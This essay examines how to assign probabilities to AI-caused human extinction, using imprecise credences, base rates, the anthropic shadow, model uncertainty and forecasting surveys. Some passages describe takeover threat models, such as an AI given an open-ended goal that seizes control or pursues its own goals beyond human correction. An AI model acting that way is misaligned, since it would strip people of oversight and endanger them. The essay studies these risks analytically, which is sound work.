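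A 90-year-old will almost certainly die within thirty years, even though any detailed prediction of how, such as a fall on the stairs next March, is improbable. Mowshowitz thinks the danger from AI is similar. He expects somebody to give a very capable AI an open-ended goal, and he thinks taking control of the future would help it achieve almost any such goal, so he doesn't have to predict the goal or the AI's method.

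However, even a broad class of stories can depend on a few shared steps. All of Mowshowitz's stories require an AI that can take control and people who fail to prevent it. If a critic gives the first step a probability of 50%, and the second 40% given the first, the combined probability of the stories can't exceed 20%, however many there are. There are also many stories in which people survive, because they could adapt, muddle through or fix problems as they arise. Mowshowitz thinks that good outcomes are hard to reach and need particular things to go right. That is a substantial claim about AI, and he needs to argue for it, just as a critic needs to argue for the 40%.

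### A range instead of a number

If ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability, perhaps an ignorant person shouldn't have one. Many philosophers think she should instead have an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities. The best-known illustration is in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), where Adam Elga argues against the idea. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be odd to insist that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is 54%, or 18% or 91%, and the case has no obvious symmetry to which the principle of indifference could apply. It is more natural to say something like "between 10% and 80%".

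The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a state of mind to a committee whose members each have a precise credence. In this comparison, a person thinks rain is more likely than not only if every member does, and when new evidence arrives, every member revises their credence by Bayes' rule.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and has landed heads on about half of a hundred tosses. A second coin has never been tossed, and nobody knows whether it is biased. The evidence is equally balanced for both coins, so a person with precise credences will probably give heads a 50% chance on each, although there is far more evidence about the first. Joyce would give exactly 50% for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second. He thinks even a perfect reasoner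 should refrain from giving a precise probability when the evidence is this incomplete.

Defenders of precise credences reply that a credence of 50% is already a way to suspend judgement, and that the difference in weight affects how far new evidence moves it. If someone starts by treating every possible bias of the untested coin as equally likely, a single head should raise her credence in heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. After 50 heads in a hundred tosses, one more head would raise it only to about 50.5%. This is a good reply, but it uses the principle of indifference again when it treats every possible bias as equally likely.

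Joyce and another philosopher, Brian Weatherson, hoped that ranges would also solve the cube factory problem, by treating the possibilities equally and giving them all the same range. Rinard proves that this fails for any range that stops short of 0 and 100%. Suppose both halves of the possible lengths and all four quarters of the possible areas have a range of 10% to 90%. Some member of the committee then gives 90% to the smallest quarter of the areas. That leaves 10% for the other three quarters together, but each of them must get at least 10%. A lopsided range such as 20% to 90% fails for the lengths alone, because if one half has that range, the other half must have 10% to 80%.

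The full range, from 0 to 100%, avoids the contradiction but can make it impossible to learn. Suppose the untested coin lands heads a hundred times in a row. A committee that includes every opinion compatible with the original lack of evidence will have a member who acts as if he had already seen a million tails, and he will still put the chance of another head at about one in 10,000. Other members will be more stubborn still, so the bottom of the range stays at practically zero. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats this "belief inertia" as a known problem for the view. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it doesn't affect a large class of imprecise credences, and offers his own solution to the factory puzzle. Rinard concludes only that the puzzle is so hard for both approaches that it can't be a reason to prefer one of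 them, and she doesn't think philosophers should give up ranges.

### Elga's bets and White's coin

Elga objects that there is no good account of how someone with a range of probabilities should act. He imagines two bets on, say, whether it will rain tomorrow, offered one straight after the other to a person who knows both are coming and cares only about money. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

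Anyone with a precise credence will take at least one of bets A and B, since A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. Suppose instead that someone's credence in rain is a range from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected value of $12.50 at 10% and minus $5 at 80%, and bet B has an expected value of minus $7.50 at 10% and $10 at 80%. If she may take or leave each bet, as seems natural, then she may refuse both and give up the $5 that taking both guarantees. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

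He considers several solutions. She could bet as if her credence were 45%, the middle of the range, but then it is hard to see why she shouldn't simply have a credence of 45%. Or refusing bet A could narrow her range to 60% to 80%, so that she would want bet B. But then her choices would change her opinion about the weather, and putting on a suede jacket instead of a rain poncho would make her confident that it will stay dry. Other proposals require her to take bet B because she refused bet A, although she would stand to win or lose the same amounts on B if she had never been offered A.

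Some defenders of ranges aren't persuaded. Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. Sarah Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) argues that choices spread over time are evidence for imprecise credences, once we recognize how complicated our intuitions about rational choice are. Elga thinks that a perfectly rational person has some precise credence, but he leaves open whether the evidence permits more than one. Even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out that two people looking at the same bag could reasonably say 18% and 91%.

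Roger White's objection implies that if you have no clue whether a statement, p, is true, your credence in it should be 50%. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008), a blog post, describes the argument as he gave it in a talk. Somebody who knows whether p is true covers the heads and tails markings on a fair coin, then writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with "p" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if p is true and tails if p is false, so you should now be exactly as confident in heads as in p. White thinks seeing the "p" gives you no reason to change your confidence in either. You gave heads 50% before the toss, so you should still give it 50%, and your credence in p must have been 50% all along.

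Joyce replies that your credence in heads should widen to match your credence in p, so after watching a fair coin land you would give heads anything from 0 to 100%. This seems strange, and Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that it leads to inconsistent beliefs. The Reflection Principle, also due to van Fraassen, is roughly that you should already have the credence you expect to have later. You know before the toss that your credence in heads will widen whichever side lands up, so by the principle it should already be wide, even though you know the coin is fair. Topey concludes that Joyce's side must either find a good reason to reject the principle or accept a precise credence in this case.

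White's argument is less convincing when there are more than two possibilities. Let p be "the aliens will kill everyone", and suppose that someone gives it 12.5% because it is one of eight endings on her list. When the coin lands with "p" facing up, her credence in heads should fall to 12.5%. The claim that it should stay at 50% therefore assumes that she was evenly balanced about p to begin with. If she were equally clueless about each of the eight endings, White's reasoning would give 50% to each. He could reply that nobody can be clueless about all eight in this sense, but then he would have to say which of them get 50%. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also argues that his defence of indifference fails.

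### What a radical agnostic would believe about extinction

If a radical agnostic relies on the principle of indifference, she has to choose a list of futures before she can assign extinction a probability, and she can get 1% or 99% depending on the list. By White's argument, as by Alexander's rule, she should say 50%, but only if she doesn't lean either way. Cowen does lean, since he expects the good to outweigh the bad. Elga would ask her for a precise number without telling her which. She could say 1% and still be rational by his argument, but she couldn't give her ignorance as the reason the number is so low.

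Joyce's view seems closest to what Cowen means by radical agnosticism. On this view, if an agnostic knows nothing relevant, her credence in extinction should be a very wide range, perhaps everything from 0 to 100%. She then can't call extinction a "distant possibility", because that would require every probability in the range to be low. The range will include 60%, and the fact that nobody can foresee the future is no reason to exclude it. Nor can she call extinction likely, because the range will also include 1%.

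Cowen's own credence can't be as wide as that. By his account, a good formal paper would make the danger more credible to him, but reading it wouldn't change the range of a committee with enough stubborn members. He also treats extinction as unlikely, so he must have some reason for leaving out the members who disagree. The only evidence his March post offers for leaving them out is the history of earlier technologies, such as fire and printing.

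## What past technologies and past survival can show

The strongest repair of Cowen's argument rests on that history and builds on the first of Alexander's three guesses. In this version, humanity has survived every invention so far, so a new one probably won't kill everyone, and long, speculative arguments about AI shouldn't move a sensible person far from that starting point. Like the traveller who stopped believing her astrologer, that person falls back on a probability that has other support. The reasoning is sound if the record supports a low probability for AI.

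### A hundred harmless inventions

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines someone arguing that there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among past cases. Taken literally, this one is exactly zero, which is too confident, just as three heads in a row wouldn't prove that a coin can't land tails. A standard correction is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. If an outcome has occurred s times in n trials, the rule gives its probability on the next trial as

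P = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no catastrophes in 100 inventions, that is 1/102, or just under 1%.

This is low, but the same reasoning gives humanity only about a 50% chance (101/201) of surviving the next hundred inventions. It would also have given the first invention a 50% chance of killing everyone. The reasoning assumes that every invention carries the same unknown chance of catastrophe, independently of the others. It also assumes that, before any results come in, every value of that chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. The second assumption matters less as the number of inventions grows. After a hundred harmless inventions, a common alternative that gives more initial weight to values near 0 and 100% puts the chance that the next one is catastrophic at about 0.5%.

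The first assumption is the more serious problem, because a printing press and a hydrogen bomb don't carry the same chance of killing everyone. Anyone in 1440 who understood how a press worked could see that it had no way to do so. Its safety is therefore little evidence about inventions that could kill everyone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a species-destroying comet or asteroid. He counts the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk.

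If only inventions that might have killed everyone count as trials, there are very few. With three trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/5, or 20%. With nuclear weapons alone, it gives 1/3, which matches Alexander's original estimate, though he used a different method. Neither figure is very reliable, because with so few trials the answer mostly reflects the starting assumption. The 1% figure is no better, because it counts dozens of inventions that nobody had reason to fear.

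Cowen's defenders could reply that the list is short because extinction is so hard to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. This is a better reason for a low starting probability than any count of inventions. It has less force against an adversary that can plan, because such an adversary, unlike a plague, could search for survivors.

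### Species with more intelligent successors

Alexander responds to the base rate from the hundred inventions with a different one. He says a sapient species has created a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. By Laplace's rule, twelve out of twelve implies a 13/14 chance, or about 93%, that the next successor will do the same. He uses this example to show how easy it is to produce a rival base rate, and his own estimate is far lower.

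The fossil evidence supports a weaker claim. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, say that our lineage probably drove some other species of hominins (humans and their close extinct relatives) to extinction, citing work on competition between modern humans and Neanderthals. That falls well short of claiming that it wiped out all of a dozen. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million, and fossils from Kenya suggest that the two lived in the same region for nearly half a million years, which doesn't look like a swift extermination. Even for the Neanderthals, researchers disagree about how much climate and small populations contributed to their extinction, and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA.

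A species can also disappear without being wiped out, when its whole population gradually evolves into a new species. The comparison with AI needs cases in which two separate populations met and one displaced the other, and there are only a few good candidates. These cases show that a population can wipe out a rival without planning to, simply by taking its food and land.

A pessimist might do better with a larger reference class, all the animals that now share the planet with humans. People have greatly raised the extinction rate for many of them, but most species are still here, and some, such as rats and crows, thrive around people. This class therefore supports an estimate of extinction risk somewhere between 0% and 100%, not at either extreme.

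### Why a base rate needs a causal argument

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate. People on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and Alexander repeats their advice that the only way to win is not to play. An AI more capable than people would be both a new invention and a more intelligent newcomer, so it would belong to both classes, and counting the past cases in each doesn't show which class matters more.

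Insurers deal with the same problem. One driver may be twenty years old, a nurse and the owner of a red car, and each of those groups has its own accident rate. An insurer with millions of records can check which traits are associated with accidents, then use the narrowest group that still has enough drivers for a reliable figure. This method doesn't work for AI because the narrow class, technologies more capable than the people who made them, has no past cases, and nobody has the data to find out which of the broader classes gives better predictions.

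Humanity survived past inventions because most did nothing unless somebody used them, their accidents were local, and people could study the wreckage and build a safer version. The Neanderthals, by contrast, met beings who pursued their own goals and competed with them for the same things. Inventions are the better guide to AI if AI systems remain tools that people can correct, and displaced species are the better guide if the systems come to pursue their own goals and people can't correct them. Choosing between these reference classes takes a causal argument about AI, which the base rate was supposed to make unnecessary.

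A low starting probability still determines how strong those arguments must be. Moving from the 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to Alexander's 33% (odds of 1 to 2) requires evidence about fifty times as likely to turn up with a fatal invention as with a harmless one. Learning only that AI can act on its own would be enough if a fatal invention would almost certainly have that ability and just one harmless invention in fifty would. Cowen could dispute the claim about fatal inventions, because nobody has ever seen one and so nobody can say what it would be like.

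### When nobody would be left to keep the record

If any invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the same problem distorts estimates of risk from asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and similar events. People base those estimates on how often such events have happened, but the worst ones leave no one to observe them. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody would have survived to observe.

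A simple model in Ćirković (2007), *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening during some past period, and people had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such histories, 500 contain no catastrophe, and 50 of the other 500 leave survivors. People are therefore alive at the end of 550 histories, but they find a catastrophe in their past in only 50 of them, or 9%. If they took 9% as the risk, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. If the catastrophe were always fatal, they would never find one in their past, however common it was. By the same logic, survivors would find a series of harmless inventions in their past even if most inventions were deadly.

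In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) replies that this uses only half the evidence. We can see what he means by adding a second, safer possibility to the model.

| Out of 1,000 histories | If the chance of catastrophe is 50% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 500 | 900 |
| Catastrophe, with survivors | 50 | 10 |
| Catastrophe, no survivors | 450 | 90 |

Suppose people start out thinking high and low danger equally likely, and then find no catastrophe in their past. Among the histories in which people survive, 91% have a clean record if the danger is high (500 of 550) and 99% if it is low (900 of 910). The clean record alone hardly distinguishes the two, and this is the effect that worries Ćirković. But people are also much more likely to survive if the danger is low (910 histories against 550). Taking both facts into account, they should compare 900 histories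 with 500 and raise their credence in low danger from 50% to 64%. An immortal watching from another planet would draw the same conclusion from the same record. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel, so the record is a reliable guide to the true rate of catastrophe.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, by Toby Crisford, uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that people can treat their own survival as evidence about risk, though some people object that they could never have observed the alternative. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If her survival were not evidence of which gun she has, she would have no reason to prefer keeping it for a second round over switching. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds in about half of all games, while players who switch survive both in about one game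 in a thousand.

Crisford, who describes himself as extremely uncertain, finds one way the shadow could hold, which requires two assumptions. The first is that there are a very large number of inhabited planets, so that somebody would be around to look back whatever the risk. The second is that each observer should compare herself only with those who live at the same point in their own planet's history. He thinks the second assumption is arbitrary, and hard even to define once the comparison includes aliens. Alexey Turchin still defends the shadow. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, he argues that the main counterarguments fail, and that Earth's climate may have stayed habitable by luck and may be easier to tip into a deadly greenhouse state than its history suggests.

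The roulette case makes Thomas's side more convincing. A pessimist therefore shouldn't dismiss Cowen's history just because survivors can only look back on a past that didn't kill them. A hundred harmless inventions are good evidence that inventions of that sort are rarely fatal. But Thomas notes that people have little evidence when a catastrophe would be of a new kind.

### The natural extinction rate

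Humanity's survival is much stronger evidence about dangers that have existed for as long as people have than about newer ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given how long humans have lasted. They assumed a constant yearly rate, μ, which makes the chance of surviving t years e^(−μt). If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they treat anything higher as practically ruled out. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given humans a one-in-ten chance, so risks above that limit are ruled out less firmly. Both limits would be lower if humans have existed for more than 200,000 years.

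| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk almost certainly below | Yearly risk probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans, from a Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

Over a century, the highest of these figures comes to about 0.7% and the lowest to about 0.01%.

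Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who wrote before Thomas, took the shadow seriously. They supposed that humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past, and asked whether this could make a dangerous world look safe. They found that it mostly couldn't. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years and the step took a million years on average, nearly all the rare lineages that reached it would have done so early, and would look back on a record of about 1,000 years, not 200,000. In their simplest model, correcting for this effect always raises the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

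The bias becomes severe only if the step could almost never happen early. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals and the frequency of large asteroid impacts, neither of which depends much on humans having been lucky.

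None of this applies to new technologies, because the method works only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. Humanity's survival for two hundred thousand years before nuclear weapons existed is no evidence about the risk they pose. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. They conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that the evidence about man-made risks is thin and the estimates are speculative.

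Cowen argues that the benefits of AI include help with other existential risks. If natural risks are as small as these limits imply, nearly all of that help would have to come from reducing dangers that people create.

### Earlier warnings about AI

People who think AI is safe also point to a much shorter record, that of AI itself. Earlier warnings came to nothing, they say, so there is no reason to heed the latest. Alexander replies in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), where one of his examples is SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed that year. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of computation to train. As Alexander tells it, opponents said that the worriers had feared models at 10^23 operations, then at 10^24, and were now fretting about 10^25. (The bill's threshold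 was in fact 10^26.)

He compares the worriers to a doctor whose patient is trying an experimental drug. She warns him that 100 mg may not be safe, and he takes it and is fine. She says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg, and he is fine each time. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. His surviving the smaller doses didn't prove her wrong, because she had said only that nobody knew which dose would be fatal.

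The more confident a warning was, the more a false alarm should count against the person who gave it. Alexander gives an example from the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon that the West sends carries a 2% chance that Russia will respond with a tactical nuclear weapon. On another, the chance is zero. Someone who gives the two theories even odds and then sees three such deliveries pass without a nuclear strike should lower her credence in the first theory only to 48.5%. If that theory had put the chance at 50% each time, her credence in it should have fallen to about 11%. People who gave some earlier AI model a 2% chance of causing a disaster have therefore lost almost no credibility, while those who said it would probably cause one have lost a good deal.

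Alexander also limits his defence. He invents a pundit, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. The doctor's excuse doesn't apply to her, because the danger doesn't build from one election to the next until it becomes certain. Drug doses are different, he says, because even water is toxic in a large enough quantity. He likens AI to the drugs, because it has to become powerful at some level of technological advance.

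That last step is open to question. Alexander is right that it would be astonishing if no AI could ever break into important computer systems, and an AI that could would surely be dangerous. But whether any level of ability is fatal to humanity also depends on what AI systems aim at and how well people control them. A fair version of the drug story must allow for the possibility that no dose the patient could take would kill him.

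Suppose the doctor starts with a 50% credence that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 mg. She divides the other 50% equally among four steps of 250 mg, so she gives the first step a 12.5% chance of killing the patient. If he survives the first three steps, her credence that the drug is harmless should rise to 80%. But the chance that the next step kills him also rises, to 20%, because any fatal dose up to 1,000 mg must now lie in the fourth step. So the patient is right that the drug looks safer, and the doctor is also right to worry more about the next dose than she did about the first. A doctor who had started at 99% would put the risk of the fourth step at only about 0.25% after the same three doses.

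## How far estimates of the risk can be trusted

The two doctors disagree about the fourth dose only because they started with different beliefs. People's estimates of the risk from AI also depend heavily on their prior beliefs, which usually rest on an argument that may be wrong.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the argument or model behind a probability estimate is itself sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much difference this doubt should make. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe, they point out, has really calculated what it would be if her argument were sound. The overall probability must also include the chance of catastrophe if it isn't:

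P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose a report concludes that the risk of some disaster is one in a billion. A careful reader finds no mistake in it, but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains one, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Together those chances make one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so the reader's estimate should be just over one in a million. If the disaster did happen, the report would most likely have contained a mistake.

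The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that AI is 95% likely to kill everyone. He thinks there is a 40% chance the argument is flawed, and he would put the risk at 5% without the argument. His overall estimate should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 59%.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall estimate |
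|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1% | 40% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 33% | 40% | 5% | about 22% |
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 59% |

Doubt about an argument moves each estimate towards the figure in the third column, which is the estimate the person would give without that argument. This raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, by an amount that depends on that figure. If the pessimist would still say 50% without his argument, the same doubt lowers his estimate only to 77%.

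Flawed arguments are common enough to affect how far risk estimates can be trusted. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes can lie in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of the lithium-7 in the bomb. Before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old.

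Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders, which critics feared might create black holes or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the yearly risk from such matter below two in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps, and even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case, which relied on past survival, made no allowance for the anthropic shadow. Ord and colleagues call this a demonstrated flaw. If Thomas is right about the shadow, the flaw may have been minor, which is a further reason to be modest about spotting errors.

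*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of an even smaller probability, below 10^−40. That figure holds only if the calculation behind it is correct. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so the figure is of no use as an estimate of the danger.

A better way to become confident is to add arguments that don't rely on one another. Mangano and a colleague did this in their written analysis. They argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once, and that black holes stable enough to be dangerous would also need to shed their electric charge, which they probably couldn't do. Even if both arguments failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument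 independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

Hardly anyone offers a calculation like these for AI. But someone who says that AI systems are only tools, and so could not possibly kill everyone, is claiming a very small probability based on one argument. If she is 99% sure of the argument and would put the risk at 10% if it were wrong, she should put the overall risk at no less than 0.1%.

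Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is flawed and that people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that their argument is sound still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Believing several models at once

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who describes himself as an agnostic about existential risk, thinks that someone who doesn't fully trust any one argument about it should divide her credence among different approaches. These include extrapolating from humanity's survival so far, deferring to experts on each danger, and weighing the arguments herself. Another is to infer, from the fact that nobody has found signs of life elsewhere, that something usually destroys intelligent species before they spread among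 the stars. Some of these approaches lead to alarming estimates, and an agnostic can't confidently rule them out.

Chappell concludes that any credence from 0.1% to 5% in a global existential catastrophe this century would be reasonable, and he leans towards 1%. The range covers all causes, including nuclear war, engineered plagues and AI. He admits that the numbers are basically made up.

For example, suppose someone gives 90% of her credence to an approach that puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, 9% to one that puts it at 1%, and 1% to one that puts it at 50%. Her overall estimate is 0.009% + 0.09% + 0.5%, or about 0.6%. Most of this comes from the approach she trusts least. If somebody refuted that approach, her estimate would fall to about 0.1%. Chappell can imagine arguments that would bring his own estimate down from 1% to 0.1%, but he can't easily imagine any that would leave nothing to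 worry about.

The method's weakness is that it doesn't supply the weights. To stay at or below 5%, Chappell can give no more than about 15% weight to an approach that puts the risk at 33%. A reader who thought Alexander as likely to be right as Chappell would end up at about 17%. People can also change the total by splitting one approach into several, much as the astronomers could by listing more ways the alien visit might end.

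The bottom of Chappell's range is easier to defend than the top. An agnostic whose estimate is below 0.1% would have to give less than 1 in 300 of her credence to Alexander's estimate of 33%, and someone that sure he is wrong isn't agnostic about his arguments. Similarly, an estimate above 90% is hard to defend because it requires giving very little weight to every reassuring approach.

### Tournaments and surveys

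One of Chappell's approaches is to defer to experts. The best-known attempt to collect their estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and other groups made forecasts and could earn money by persuading one another. The participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting things like elections and wars. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

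| Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups closer, and the organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Follow-up research traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

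In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median probability of extinction from AI, or of something similarly permanent and severe, was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second probability can't logically be higher than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way it could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a change of wording shouldn't double the answer. Critics also worry that researchers who were already concerned were more likely to reply.

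People also garble estimates when they repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at more than 10%. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he meant over the next decade, but a column in The Irish Times gave the same figure for the period up to 2030. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but over four years it is about 2.6% a year.

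### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, though they don't object to academic forecasting. They consider three ways in which a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. She can use past cases, but none are similar enough to AI. She can use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and how people will govern it. Or she can rely on her own judgement, but they say that the reasons participants gave in the tournament were much like those anyone might give in conversation. One participant suggested that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe people out.

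Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't make up for her being unable to explain her judgement. They say that a good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that ordinary scoring would hardly reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score higher under the logarithmic scoring rule. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

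The numbers are so large because the two forecasters agree on 99 of every 100 events and are answering different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. A test could therefore show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers in general. But there aren't a thousand dangers resembling AI that exceeds human ability, so a forecaster who failed the test could still reply that the danger from AI is different.

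Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also infinitely penalises anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. These are good reasons to discount the estimates somewhat, but how much is another matter of judgement. People may also underestimate the risk, since a disaster that has never happened is easy to dismiss.

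Somebody has to guess two of the terms in Ord's formula, because no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong or what the risk would be if it were. A rough guess is enough to show that nobody should believe an estimate of one in a billion, but not enough to choose between 3% and 12%.

However, a government that ignores estimates of the risk still has to choose a policy, and carrying on as before is one of its options. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to go on, but NASA's managers still had to choose between launching and waiting. In such cases people have to use imprecise and disputed estimates because they have nothing better.

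Another reply is that unreliable risk estimates weaken the arguments on both sides. Aryeh Englander, who studies AI risk, made this point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed that restrictive policies are likely to increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He didn't think it followed that governments should restrict AI, and he was happy for them to look for policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates.

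How accurate an estimate has to be also depends on the decision. A commenter on the blog of Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, says people care about p(doom) because it affects how much they would give up to lower it. Suppose a safety measure is worth taking if the chance of extinction by AI is above 0.2%. The experts' median and the superforecasters' median are far apart, but both are above 0.2%, so either one justifies the measure. If the measure is worth taking only above 2%, the two medians lead to different decisions, and it matters a great deal which is right.

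Numbers also make it easier to see what would change someone's mind. Suppose a sceptic and a worrier agree that AI couldn't kill everyone without first causing a major cyberattack. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and extinction a 0.01% chance, while the worrier gives them 80% and 10%. If the attack happens, the sceptic should raise her estimate of extinction from 0.01% to 1%, and the worrier should raise his from 10% to 12.5%. Nobody could have calculated these changes if the two had said only "very unlikely" and "quite possible".

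Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford whose book *Prophecy* (2026) is about prediction and power, takes a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In a passage quoted by The Irish Times, she writes that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless". She contrasts the superforecasters' 0.38% with the 30.5% chance that a group of nine expert forecasters gave of AI killing most of humanity. The comparison overstates the disagreement a little, because the second figure covers the period to 2200 instead of 2100 and doesn't require extinction, but these differences are unlikely to account for an eightyfold gap.

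The gap between the two groups' estimates means that at least one group is badly wrong, and an outsider who can't tell which should be less sure of either. But it doesn't mean that both are clueless. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She couldn't judge that if she were clueless about the risk, so she must believe that some evidence favours a low figure.

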